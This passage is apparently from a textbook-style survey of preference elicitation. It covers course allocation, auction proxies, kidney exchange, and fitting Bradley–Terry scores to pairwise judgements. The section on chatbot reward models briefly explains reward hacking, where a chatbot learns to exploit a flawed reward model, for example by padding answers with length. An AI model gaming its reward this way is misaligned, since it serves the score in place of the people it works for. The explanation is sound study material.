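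The guarantee on regret assumes that every answer is right. Suppose the student's true w is 0.8, which makes X the best flat, but they misread the first question and say they prefer Z. The agent rules out every w above 0.6, including the true one. The student then correctly says that Z is better than Y. The agent calculates a maximum regret of zero and stops, although Z is 0.2 worse for the student than X. If a new flat scores 0.8 for closeness and 0.2 for cheapness, and the student says they prefer it to Z, w must be above two-thirds. No weight fits all the answers, so the agent can no longer calculate regret.

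One remedy is to allow a margin of error. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a person who prefers one outcome to another may be wrong by a small amount of utility. With a margin of 0.05, the student's first answer would show only that w is at most 0.65. This protects against mistakes when two options are almost equally good, which is probably when people make most of them. It doesn't help when someone misreads the question. To allow for this student's mistake, the margin would have to be 0.2, and the answer would show only that w is at most 0.8, which the agent already knew.

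### Learning from unreliable answers

Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization*, do without exact limits on the weights. They study combinatorial optimisation, in which a solver builds the best possible solution from parts, such as a delivery route from individual stops. The program uses pairwise comparisons to learn a weight for each of the user's several objectives, such as driving time and fuel, and the solver uses those weights to build a solution.

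The program fits the weights with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone picks an option depends on how much higher it scores than the alternative. It looks for the weights that make the user's answers most probable, a method called *maximum likelihood*. Each answer moves the weights towards the chosen option, and a surprising answer moves them further. An answer has about 5% of its full effect if the chosen option already scored 3 points higher than the alternative, and about 95% if it scored 3 points lower. A mistaken answer can therefore move the weights a long way in the wrong direction, but it doesn't rule out any weights, so later answers can correct it.

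To choose its questions, the program keeps 25 estimates of the weights. It gives priority to options that score well on average or on which the estimates disagree, and disagreement counts for less as the interview goes on. It also takes the two options from different clusters so that they aren't nearly identical. Earlier methods used a solver to construct each question, which can keep the user waiting. Defresne and colleagues instead generate 10,000 random options in advance, and the program picks from those. Some of these options break the problem's constraints, but people can still compare them.

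They tested the program by having it choose a computer from about 60,000 feasible combinations of parts. Each of 20 simulated users answered 100 questions. In the table, regret is a share of the best possible utility, and "satisfied" users are those who were indifferent between the program's computer and their true favourite.

| Method | Regret | Questions to reach 10% regret | Satisfied users | Training time |
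|---|---|---|---|---|
| SetMargin | 4.9% | 62 | 75% | 348 seconds |
| Choice Perceptron | 6.6% | 51 | 55% | 64 seconds |
| Defresne and colleagues | 2.2% | 50 | 80% | 4 seconds |

The advantage was larger on a routing task with ten stops. The new program had a regret of 0.5%, compared with 2.7% for the Choice Perceptron. It reached 10% regret after 20 questions, while the Choice Perceptron needed 66. With 20 stops, the Choice Perceptron's solver took 52 seconds to construct each question, while the new program took four milliseconds to pick one.

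Defresne and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. On the computer task, regret was 8.0% when the method chose questions only by how much the estimates disagreed, and 2.7% when it chose them only by how good the options seemed, compared with 2.2% for the full method. This supports the reasoning behind UTPref, since questions about options the user might want helped more than questions that only reduced uncertainty. Removing the clusters had an even larger effect, raising regret on the routing task from 0.5% to 13.5%, because nearly all the questions were then about two similar routes.

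These results come from simulated users, whose mistakes followed the Bradley–Terry model. Real people may misunderstand the same kind of question every time, and more answers wouldn't correct that. The program also has no rule for when to stop asking questions, which Defresne and colleagues leave for future work. Every simulated user answered 100. A regret-based agent can use its limit on how much the user could still lose to decide when to stop, although that limit holds only if the user's answers are right.

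### The next decision

A model of someone's preferences that is precise enough for one decision may be too vague for the next. After the student gave two truthful answers in favour of Z, the agent knew that w was between 0.4 and 0.6 and that Z was the best flat. If someone else rents Z that afternoon, the agent has to choose between X and Y, each of which now has a maximum regret of 0.2. One more question would show which is better, but if the agent has to act while the student is in a lecture, it can only guess.

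An agent that will make many decisions for the same person may therefore do better to learn the weights themselves. In the routing test, the program learned from 50 problems and then planned routes for ten new ones. This assumes that users balance the objectives the same way each time.

Zilberstein and colleagues had a similar reason for learning the full set of weights. They wanted to improve the US policy for allocating donor hearts, and what a policy can achieve changes with donor supply and clinical practice. So they asked people to compare hypothetical results of whole policies, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list and better survival after transplants, whether or not any current policy could achieve them. They combined the answers into one utility function and optimised a policy for it. By that measure, the new policy achieved 95% of what would have been possible with hindsight,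 compared with 66% for the current one. Each participant answered about 40 questions, which is reasonable for a national policy but a lot for a one-year lease.

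## Learning how students and bidders value bundles

A flat is one thing with many attributes, but a student registering for courses has to choose several things at once. Each course then works like a yes/no attribute of the student's schedule, which either includes the course or doesn't. A student who takes five courses can choose from 53,130 schedules if 25 courses are on offer, and from almost 20 billion if 300 are.

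The value of a *bundle*, such as a course schedule, often differs from the sum of its items' values. Items are *complements* if they are worth more together than separately, like a statistics course and a finance course that relies on it. They are *substitutes* if they are worth less together, like two similar introductions to marketing.

The swaps that a robot used to learn Susan's preferences about clothes are of little use here. Two bundles form a swap if they are identical except that one has an extra item. As long as people can discard what they don't want, they never prefer the smaller bundle, so their answer shows at most that the extra item has some value. An agent needs numerical values, or comparisons in which each bundle has something the other lacks.

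### Mistakes on the Course Match form

Columbia Business School and the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School assign courses with a system called Course Match. It gives every student a nearly equal budget of artificial money and searches for prices at which demand roughly matches the number of seats. Each student then gets the schedule they value most among those they can afford.

In the standard version, students enter a base value from 0 to 100 for each course. They can also enter an adjustment from −200 to 200 for any pair of courses, positive for complements and negative for substitutes. The value of a schedule is the sum of its base values and adjustments. With 25 courses, a complete report has 25 base values and 300 adjustments.

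*Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) describes a laboratory test of this form by the economists Eric Budish and Judd Kessler. Students gave base values to only half of the 25 courses. They entered 1.08 adjustments on average, and the median was zero. Budish and Kessler also asked them to compare the schedule they received with several others. About 16% of the answers contradicted what they had entered on the form, and in those cases the median difference between the schedules' reported values was 13%. This method counts every contradiction as a mistake on the form, although some may have been mistakes in the comparisons.

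### Comparing whole schedules

Soumalias and colleagues keep the form and add optional questions that ask the student to choose between two complete schedules. A program first uses the form to train a neural network that predicts the student's utility for any schedule. By design, the network assigns an empty schedule a value of zero and never lowers a schedule's value when a course is added, since students can drop courses before classes begin. Otherwise the network can represent any pattern of complements and substitutes, including interactions among three or more courses, which the form can't express.

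Each student has a separate network. A shared network could use similarities between students, but then one student's answers might affect another's schedule. Students would also have a reason to wait until others had answered.

The program estimates course prices before asking any questions so that it can focus on schedules the student can afford. It picks the affordable schedule with the highest predicted utility among those the student hasn't yet compared. It then uses binary search to find that schedule's place in a ranked list built from earlier answers. On average, 25 questions settled the order of 56 pairs of schedules, versus 32 pairs when the program compared each new schedule only with the student's favourite so far.

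Once a schedule has its place in the list, the program retrains the network with the Bradley–Terry model. The comparisons override the form because they are assumed to contain fewer mistakes.

Soumalias and colleagues illustrate this with four courses and a student whose true values are additive. Courses A and B cost 0.6 each, C and D cost 0.3 each, and the student has a budget of 1. The student wants two courses and can afford any pair except A and B.

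| | A | B | C | D | Best affordable schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 85 | 70 | 50 | 40 | A and C |
| Values on the form | 75 | 77 | 42 | 45 | B and D |
| After one question | 80 | 72 | 42 | 45 | A and D |
| After two questions | 80 | 72 | 47 | 40 | A and C |

The program first asks the student to choose between A with D and B with D. They choose A with D, so the program raises its estimate for A and lowers its estimate for B. It then asks them to choose between A with C and A with D, and uses the answer to correct the order of C and D. The estimates are still wrong, but they now rank all the affordable pairs correctly. The student gets a schedule worth 135 to them instead of one worth 110.

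For the main test, Soumalias and colleagues simulated 100 students who each wanted five of 25 courses. They matched the simulated students' mistakes on the form to those made in the laboratory and assumed that every comparison was correct. The table gives utility as a percentage of what the average student would get if the system knew everyone's true preferences.

| Method | Average student | Worst-off student |
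|---|---|---|
| Students choose in random order, using their forms | 76.5 | 30.3 |
| Course Match | 79.3 | 41.5 |
| Course Match and 1 question | 80.1 | 42.6 |
| Course Match and 10 questions | 87.6 | 52.2 |
| Course Match and 20 questions | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Course Match with no mistakes on the form | 98.8 | 72.7 |

Ten questions helped the average student more than switching from random order to Course Match did. The questions had to be well chosen, because ten random ones raised the average only to 79.9. Nearly all the loss came from students' mistakes. The last row suggests that the form's restriction to pairs of courses does little harm, though that depends on how the simulator generates preferences.

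A student can also end up worse off by answering. When only one student answered ten questions, that student got a better schedule in 78.5% of cases and a worse one in 10.4%.

The assumption that students compare schedules perfectly is optimistic. Two five-course schedules can include ten different courses between them, and Braziunas and Boutilier cited evidence that people struggle to compare options with more than five or six attributes. Soumalias and colleagues report that the gains remain high even when students answer many questions wrongly. But *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same system loses half its benefit if 16% of the answers are wrong.

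### What comparisons alone can teach

Ten questions help a lot here because the program already has the form of the preferences. Balcan, Vitercik and White (2016), in *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied a learner that receives random bundles and can ask only which of any two is worth more. Because the answers only rank the bundles, the learner's task is to predict new comparisons rather than the values themselves.

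Many of their results concern *submodular* values, which have diminishing returns: an item adds no more to a large bundle than it would to a smaller bundle contained in it. If f(S) is the value of bundle S, this means that

f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T) ≤ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)

whenever T includes everything in S and i is an item outside T. Submodular values allow substitutes but not complements.

Balcan and colleagues count a wrong prediction as an error only if one bundle is worth at least α times as much as the other, so the learner doesn't have to get close comparisons right. They call this learning *with separation* α. As in PAC learning, the learner may make such an error with probability at most ε on a random pair.

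Their algorithm uses the fact that additive weights can approximate submodular values. If extra items never lower the value and there are n items, it is possible to give each item a weight so that

f(S) ≤ √w(S) ≤ √n × f(S)

for every bundle S, where w(S) is the total weight of its items. If one bundle is worth more than √n times as much as another, it must therefore also have the larger total weight. So additive weights rank two bundles correctly if their values are far enough apart, even though the values themselves aren't additive.

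The learner doesn't know these weights, and it can't tell which bundles are far enough apart. The algorithm deals with this in four steps:

1. It sets aside some of the random bundles as *landmarks* and sorts them by asking for comparisons. For an error of 5% and 95% confidence, it uses about 240 landmarks.
2. For each pair of landmarks, it looks for a set of weights and a threshold that separate the remaining bundles. Those worth less than the lower landmark must have total weights below the threshold, and those worth more than the higher landmark must have total weights above it. Such a rule is a *linear separator*.
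3. It keeps the pairs for which it finds a separator that makes no mistakes. If one of these pairs lies between the landmarks of another, it discards the wider pair.
4. To compare two new bundles, it looks for a separator that puts them on opposite sides, and predicts that the bundle above the threshold is worth more.

A separator exists whenever the two landmarks differ by a factor of more than √n. The algorithm discards the wider pairs because their separators may misclassify bundles that fall between the landmarks.

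With 100 items, √n is 10, so the guarantee covers only pairs in which one bundle is worth at least ten times as much as the other. It does not cover a choice between schedules worth 135 and 110. The number of random bundles needed grows as n/ε³, which is 800,000 for 100 items and an error of 5%, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

No algorithm can improve the separation much. Balcan and colleagues proved that if the number of random examples grows only as a fixed power of n, the separation must grow at least as fast as the cube root of n divided by log n. Their proof constructs many bundles, each of which can have a high or a low value regardless of the others. Comparisons between the bundles in the sample then give no information about the rest, so the learner has to guess. The theorem describes what happens as n grows, and because of the constants and the logarithm in the proof,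 it rules out nothing for exactly 100 items.

Asking for values instead of comparisons wouldn't solve the problem. No known method approximates every submodular function to within a factor smaller than √n, even when it learns from random bundles labelled with their exact values. The main obstacle is that submodular functions vary so widely.

The guarantee improves if returns diminish only slightly. If every item keeps at least 80% of its stand-alone value when it joins all the others, the separation falls to 1.25, however many items there are.

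If items interact only in groups of at most k, no separation is needed. The groups can contain complements, such as stamps that a collector values more as a complete set than separately. The value of a bundle is then a weighted sum with roughly nᵏ terms, and about nᵏ/ε² examples are enough, again ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

The Course Match form has this structure, with k equal to 2. For 25 courses and an error of 5%, the formula gives 250,000 examples. A simpler method would probably need fewer, because linear programming can fit a single set of weights to all the comparisons. Dividing the 325 weights by the 5% error gives 6,500 examples, which is still more questions than any student would answer. Both figures leave out constant factors.

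### Auction questions as learning questions

In a *combinatorial auction*, people bid on bundles of items, so a phone company can offer more for two neighbouring radio licences together than the sum of what it would offer for each alone. Soumalias and colleagues note that one such auction format raised more than $20 billion in spectrum sales between 2012 and 2014.

Like students, bidders can't write down a value for every bundle. Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved that if values can take any form, the communication needed to find the best allocation can grow exponentially with the number of items. *Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets* (2026) explains that practical auctions therefore use restricted forms of reports or selective questions.

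Two papers from 2004, one by Avrim Blum and colleagues and the other by Sébastien Lahaie and David Parkes, connected these questions to learning theory. In a *value query*, the bidder says how much a bundle is worth to them. This corresponds to a membership query. In a *demand query*, the bidder sees a bundle and a set of prices, and says whether they would rather buy a different bundle at those prices. This can serve as an equivalence query.

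Suppose a *proxy*, a program that bids for someone, has a model of that person's values, and the auctioneer prices every bundle at its value in the model. If the model is right, each bundle is worth exactly its price to the bidder, who has no reason to prefer one to another. If the bidder is offered one bundle and asks for a different one, the model must be wrong about at least one of the two.

Every shopper chooses at given prices, so equivalence queries do have a realistic counterpart for people, although Alanazi and colleagues doubted it. Once every bidder is satisfied with their bundle at the current prices, the allocation has the highest possible total value, so the auction can stop even if the proxies are still wrong about other bundles.

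Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, use a proxy of this kind as their baseline. The proxy keeps a list of bundles and their values, and gives any other bundle the value of the most valuable listed bundle inside it.

One simulated bidder, Cecilia, is a digital artist who would pay $720 for an iPad Air with an Apple Pencil Pro. Suppose she rejects the proxy's offer and asks for these two items plus a pair of AirPods, which she doesn't care about. The proxy asks what the three are worth, then removes one item at a time. The value is still $720 without the AirPods, so the proxy leaves them out. Removing either of the other items lowers the value, so it keeps both and adds "iPad Air and Pencil Pro, $720" to its list.

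If a bidder's preferences can be described by a list of m bundles from n items, the method takes at most m demand queries and mn value queries. It works well for someone like Cecilia, who wants a few particular combinations, but it is very inefficient for a bidder with additive values, because every bundle needs its own entry. With six items, the list would have 63 bundles, although six numbers would describe the same preferences.

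### Proxies that use a language model

Huang and colleagues tested three proxies that use a language model, each with more freedom than the one before:

| Proxy | Interactions per bidder to reach 75% of the highest possible total value |
|---|---|
| Classical proxy | 10 |
| Language model chooses the value and demand queries | about 10 |
| It also guesses the value of every other bundle | 4 |
| It also asks one open question at the start | 2 |

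The language model helped by guessing the values of bundles the bidder hadn't mentioned, using common knowledge such as what a tablet costs and which accessories go with it. The proxy reduced each guess by 25% so that it wouldn't bid too much. Having the language model choose the queries brought no improvement.

The best proxy needed a fifth as many interactions as the classical one. Huang and colleagues call the result "approximately efficient", though it achieved only 75% of the possible value. They also built a hybrid that starts with the language model and later switches to the classical method, gradually shrinking its guesses. The hybrid eventually reached the best allocation, but the classical proxy learned a bidder's exact values in about ten fewer interactions.

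A proxy can also learn much more from one open question than from one value query. When a proxy asked Cecilia what she wanted, she stated her main interest, her maximum bid for it and the kind of bundle she would consider.

The nine auctions each had six items and three bidders, and all 27 bidders were simulated. The same language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the bidders' preferences, answered for them and ran their proxies. Huang and colleagues checked that a Google model derived similar values from the same descriptions. This agreement shows that the descriptions are reasonably clear to language models, but not that real bidders have such preferences.

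The simulated values can be odd, too. When the model valued an iPad Air with an older Apple Pencil for Cecilia, it started with $600 for the tablet and $80 for the pencil. The $80 already reflected that the pencil wasn't the Pro version, but the model then took 10% off the total for the same reason. That brought the bundle to $612, which leaves only $12 for the pencil.

The simulated bidders were also honest. In this auction, people pay the value that their proxy reports for the bundle they win, so real bidders would have a good reason to understate their values when talking to their proxy. Huang and colleagues leave such strategic behaviour for future work. Their guessing method would also be hard to scale up, because it considers every bundle, and each extra item doubles the number of bundles.

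### One message in place of many questions

Soumalias and colleagues use a language model so that students don't have to make the comparisons in Course Match themselves. Students still fill in the form and also write one message in their own words. They might say that they want a day off each week, or that two courses cover the same topics. The language model uses the message to answer about 300 comparison questions for the student, and a program uses the answers to correct the student's network.

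Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model, answered 72% of the comparisons correctly when it first had to list the courses in each schedule and any complements and substitutes among them, and 60% without this step. It sometimes counted each schedule's advantages instead of weighing how much they mattered. In a small trial, OpenAI's o1 got more than 80% right, but Soumalias and colleagues stopped because of the cost.

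Because so many answers are wrong, the program uses a training method that limits the influence of answers that strongly contradict the network. It also keeps ten versions of the network and uses the differences between their predictions to decide which schedules to ask about. Replacing the training method with a standard one cut the gain in value from 19.3% to 8.3%, and choosing the schedules at random cut it to 9.9%.

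Soumalias and colleagues proved that the student's true values give the best fit under this method as long as the language model is right more than half the time. In practice that isn't enough, because mistakes don't reliably average out over only a few hundred answers. When they simulated a language model that was right 60% of the time, students got schedules worth 4% more than they would have got from the form alone, but at 55% the schedules were worth 14% less.

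The 19.3% gain is relative to the schedules that students would have got from the form. In the same simulation, the earlier system produced a gain of 14.2% when students answered 20 questions themselves. Students did better with the language model in 74% of cases and worse in 26%. Other combinations of language models produced gains of 21% to 22%. Every course had unlimited seats, so these figures measure how well the system learns what students want, not how well it allocates scarce seats.

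The students were simulated here as well. A language model wrote each message from the student's true preferences and was told to cover every group of complements and substitutes and "leave nothing out". So a simulated student who forgot most of these combinations on the form remembered all of them in the message. Real students probably wouldn't remember them all, since their median number of adjustments in the laboratory was zero. When Soumalias and colleagues asked for messages of about 180 words, the gain fell to 10%. With about 80 words it was 6.5%, too small to distinguish from chance.

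## Fitting scores to pairwise judgements in kidney allocation and chatbot training

A system that assigns courses can model each student separately, but other systems need a single set of scores that reflects many people's judgements. Those people disagree with one another and sometimes contradict themselves. The usual method is to fit one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's comparisons. Researchers have used it to score patients who need a kidney, and AI developers use it to score chatbots' answers.

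### Scores for eight kinds of patient

A person who needs a kidney may have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but isn't a biological match. A *kidney exchange* lets such patients trade donors. Software picks the trades, and it can often arrange the same number of transplants in more than one way. Suppose one patient with blood type A has a donor with type B, while two patients with type B have donors with type A. The first patient can trade with either of the other two, so one of those two has to wait. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used people's moral judgements to break such ties.

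Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people which attributes of patients ought to count. The most popular were age, health problems that people attribute to behaviour, and other health problems. The survey had mentioned age as an example, which probably made it more popular. They gave each attribute two values, producing eight patient profiles. Another 289 people then compared all 28 pairs of profiles.

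The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each profile i a positive score pᵢ. It assumes that people choose profile i over profile j with probability

P(i over j) = pᵢ ÷ (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Multiplying every score by the same number changes nothing, so only the ratios have a meaning. Many researchers work with the logarithms of the scores, sᵢ = ln pᵢ, which turn the formula into

P(i over j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

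On this scale, two options with equal scores have even chances, and an option that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time.

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the fit with three patients, a, b and c. Suppose 100 people compare each pair, and 63 choose a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c. With a's score set to 1, the best fit gives b a score of 0.57 and c a score of 0.40. These scores predict respective counts of 64, 71 and 59, because two adjustable numbers can't match all three results exactly. The fit does reproduce each patient's total wins, with 135 for a, 95 for b and 70 for c.

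The 8,092 real comparisons gave these results:

| Age | Alcoholic drinks | Other major illness | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | none | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | none | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | none | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
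| 70 | 5 a day | none | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

Three weights would describe these eight scores fairly well. Skin cancer multiplies a score by 0.24 to 0.35, whatever the patient's age and drinking. Heavy drinking multiplies it by 0.10 to 0.16, and being 70 by 0.07 to 0.11. Multiplying these factors is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so the logarithm of the score is close to an additive utility.

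The top profile scores more than four times as much as the next one, which means that about 81% of people would choose the first patient over the second. Freedman and colleagues point out that this doesn't make saving the first patient four times as important. If all 289 people had preferred the first patient, even only slightly, the fitted ratio would have been infinite.

They therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the arrangement with the highest total score among those that achieve it. They put the number of transplants first because nobody in the survey had compared one patient with two.

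In simulations of five years of matching, the standard program found a kidney for about 62% of patients with each profile. With the scores, the overall share stayed the same, but patients with the top profile were matched nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the change affected patients who are hard to match because of their own or their donors' blood types. The results barely changed when Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order, so the exchange needed only people's ranking of the profiles.

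### Scores for answers that nobody has written yet

Chatbot developers also ask raters to compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. They fit a *reward model*, a program that gives any answer a score, so that the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to these scores, predicts the raters' choices as well as possible. They then train the chatbot to write answers with high scores. This process is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

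Each patient profile appeared in about 2,000 comparisons, but a chatbot will write answers that no rater has seen. The reward model must therefore compute a score from an answer's features, much as an additive utility function computes one from a flight's attributes.

A kidney exchange uses scores to choose among patients who are already waiting, whereas training pushes the chatbot towards whatever answers score highest. If the reward model gives too much weight to length, the chatbot learns to write long answers, even if the error made little difference to the comparisons in the data. Developers call this *reward hacking*. A reward model that predicts raters' choices well can therefore still be a bad guide for training.

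### Predicting choices and finding the weights

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, distinguish between predicting which of two new options a person prefers and learning the weights in that person's utility function. They study additive utilities with m attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

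Suppose one traveller has weights of 0.6 for comfort and 0.4 for cheapness, and another has 0.9 and 0.1. The table gives the utility of one flight minus that of a second:

| How the first flight differs from the second | Weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| comfort +0.5, cheapness −0.5 | +0.10 | +0.40 |
| comfort +0.4, cheapness −0.8 | −0.08 | +0.28 |

Both travellers choose the first flight in the top row. If all the examples are like this, a learner can predict every choice correctly without distinguishing between the travellers. Its prediction for a pair like the one in the bottom row will then be wrong for one of them.

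If people make no mistakes, a learner can predict their judgements from fairly few comparisons. With m attributes, it needs about (m + log(1/δ)) ÷ ε random comparisons to have an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For twenty attributes, with ε and δ both at 5%, that is 460 comparisons, ignoring constant factors.

It may be impossible to learn the weights, however many examples there are. Ge and colleagues describe a dataset in which one option in each pair is better on every attribute. Everyone chooses that option, whatever their weights, so the choices provide no information about the weights.

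A learner that picks its own pairs doesn't have this problem. The top row of the table shows whether the weight on comfort is above one half, and the bottom row shows whether it is above two-thirds. By adjusting the differences, the learner can test any value, and six questions narrow the weight to a range of less than 0.02. With m attributes, Ge and colleagues repeat this search in m − 1 directions, which requires on the order of m log(√m/ε) questions. For twenty attributes and an error ε of 0.05, the formula gives about 130. But the learner has to be able to construct the pairs, which for a chatbot would mean writing two answers that differ by exactly the right amount in every feature.

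### When people make random mistakes

In the Bradley–Terry model, people make most of their mistakes when two options are nearly equal. Ge and colleagues proved that with this kind of noise, the number of examples needed to predict with error ε can grow exponentially with 1/ε. For an error of 5%, their argument gives at least e²⁰ examples, or about 485 million.

The proof uses a very unfavourable dataset in which every example compares the same two options, and these are so close that the person picks the better one only 50.0000002% of the time. The learner needs an enormous number of these answers to work out which option is better. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, the options differ by only about eight billionths of the utility scale, so an agent that picked the wrong one would leave the person practically no worse off. The theorem requires so many examples because it counts every wrong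 prediction equally. A measure based on regret, or the separation that Balcan and colleagues use, would not count this mistake.

Ge and colleagues also have a more encouraging result, which covers Bradley–Terry noise. If the pairs are spread out enough that near-ties are only a small part of the data, the number of examples needed grows no faster than a fixed power of 1/ε and m.

Noise in people's choices can even help a learner estimate their weights. Suppose one flight is better than another by 0.5 on comfort and by 0.1 on cheapness. Without noise, both travellers always choose it. With Bradley–Terry noise, the first traveller chooses it 58% of the time and the second 61% of the time, because the utility differences are 0.34 and 0.46. A learner with a few thousand answers could tell the travellers apart, but this inference depends on people's mistakes following the formula exactly.

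If the learner picks the pairs, Ge and colleagues have it repeat each question and take the majority answer. They show that the number of questions again grows only polynomially, but it is still impractically large. For twenty attributes and an error of 0.05, their formula requires more than three million repetitions of each question. One reason is that utilities here run only from 0 to 1, so even the best option is chosen over the worst only 73% of the time. Real people may be more reliable than that, but they may also just repeat their first answer, as Alanazi and colleagues assume.

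### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

The Bradley–Terry model predicts that the odds of people choosing a over c equal the odds of a over b multiplied by the odds of b over c. In the example with three patients, those odds are 63 to 37 and 58 to 42, so the model predicts that about 70% of people will choose a over c, close to the 72% who did.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines when this rule holds and what happens when it doesn't. The rule holds, for instance, if the winning and losing answers come independently from two sources, such as a strong chatbot and a weak one, but it may fail if someone produced each winning answer by editing the losing one.

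If the rule fails, the fitted scores still converge as the data grow, to the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, averaged over the pairs in the data. Pairs that appear more often count for more, so the scores depend on which comparisons the developers collected.

Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No scores can represent this cycle. If each pair appears equally often, the fit gives all three answers the same score. But if preferences stay the same and the pair A and B appears ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the fit ranks A first, C second and B last. It then predicts that 57% of raters will choose A over C, although two-thirds prefer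 C.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data. With 131,072 comparisons that followed the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. When the data did not follow the model, the scores approached the values the theory predicts, but the probabilities were still off by 6.6 points.

Pukdee and colleagues also identified two properties that make scores easier to learn. The *margin* is the difference between two options' true scores. When it is large, a moderate error won't reverse their order. *Connectivity* measures how well the comparisons link the options together. If raters compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, we can't tell from the data whether a poem deserves a higher score than a recipe. The researchers prove that accuracy is at least the share of pairs with a margin of k or more, minus a penalty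 proportional to 1 ÷ (k² × connectivity).

To check this on real data, they trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four chatbot datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests:

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
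| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two datasets above it despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. But the evidence is thin, because there are only four datasets and UltraFeedback would have an advantage on its own test set anyway. PKU-SafeRLHF did no worse than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of the connectivity. The test set's labels also came from another reward model rather than from people.

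### One score for people who disagree

Combining everyone's comparisons can hide a disagreement even when there is no cycle. Suppose 51% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 49% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B, but B beats C in every comparison and nearly ties with A, so B wins more comparisons overall. If each pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit puts B first, because it ranks answers by their number of wins. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) explains that ordinary reward learning follows this rule, known in voting theory as the *Borda count*, when raters differ in ways that the data don't record. The paper proposes learning a range of possible utilities for each answer, so that developers can at least see where raters disagree.

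Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, similarly fitted a distribution of patient weights to the same survey answers. With a single set of scores, the program favours a 30-year-old who rarely drinks over an otherwise identical heavy drinker every time, although some respondents chose the drinker. With the distribution, the program draws new weights each time a patient and donor join the exchange, and uses them to score that donor's possible recipients.

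In simulations, this gave donations a better average rank than the single set of scores did, without reducing the number of transplants. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the ranks came from the same randomly drawn weights the program used to choose.

### Asking the same people again

People also contradict their own earlier judgements. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to judge pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Their larger study analysed responses from 52 people. Six of the 60 pairs in each session were repeats, which the researchers disguised by reordering the patients and their attributes.

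In one of the controversial pairs, the first patient would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependents and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had one dependent and had waited seven. They also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work. People went against their own usual choice 14% of the time on this pair, and 12–14% of the time across the three controversial pairs. On three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, they did so at most 1% of the time. Only five people were consistent throughout.

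When Boerstler and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry weights to each person's answers, they found that people changed their minds more often about pairs of patients with similar scores. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the reason, since people took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain it either, since people were 99% consistent about one easy pair that differed on all five attributes.

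Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Average reversal rates ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the pair. They fitted each person's weights without the repeated pairs, so that the reversals couldn't influence the weights. Reversals were again more common when the decision was close, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

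The model also assumes the weights stay the same, but the evidence for this is weaker. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and tested it on every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of the pairs. Some of the disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session, since models of a simulated person who always followed the same rules agreed on only 89%. The remaining gap suggests people change how they decide.

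Keswani and colleagues found that some people came to rely on fewer attributes over time, while others kept using many but changed how much weight they gave each. A Bradley–Terry neural network's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for the 147 whose answers and fitted models were both stable. In the unstable group, the error rate also tended to rise the further a question came after the training questions.

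It is hard to say what an agent should do when someone drops an attribute, because the person may have decided on reflection that it doesn't matter, or may just be tired. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews in which some people, when asked for their reasons, changed their minds about whether dependents should count. A list of choices doesn't include the reasons, so the agent can't tell a considered change from a lapse of attention.

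### Why clever questions may not help

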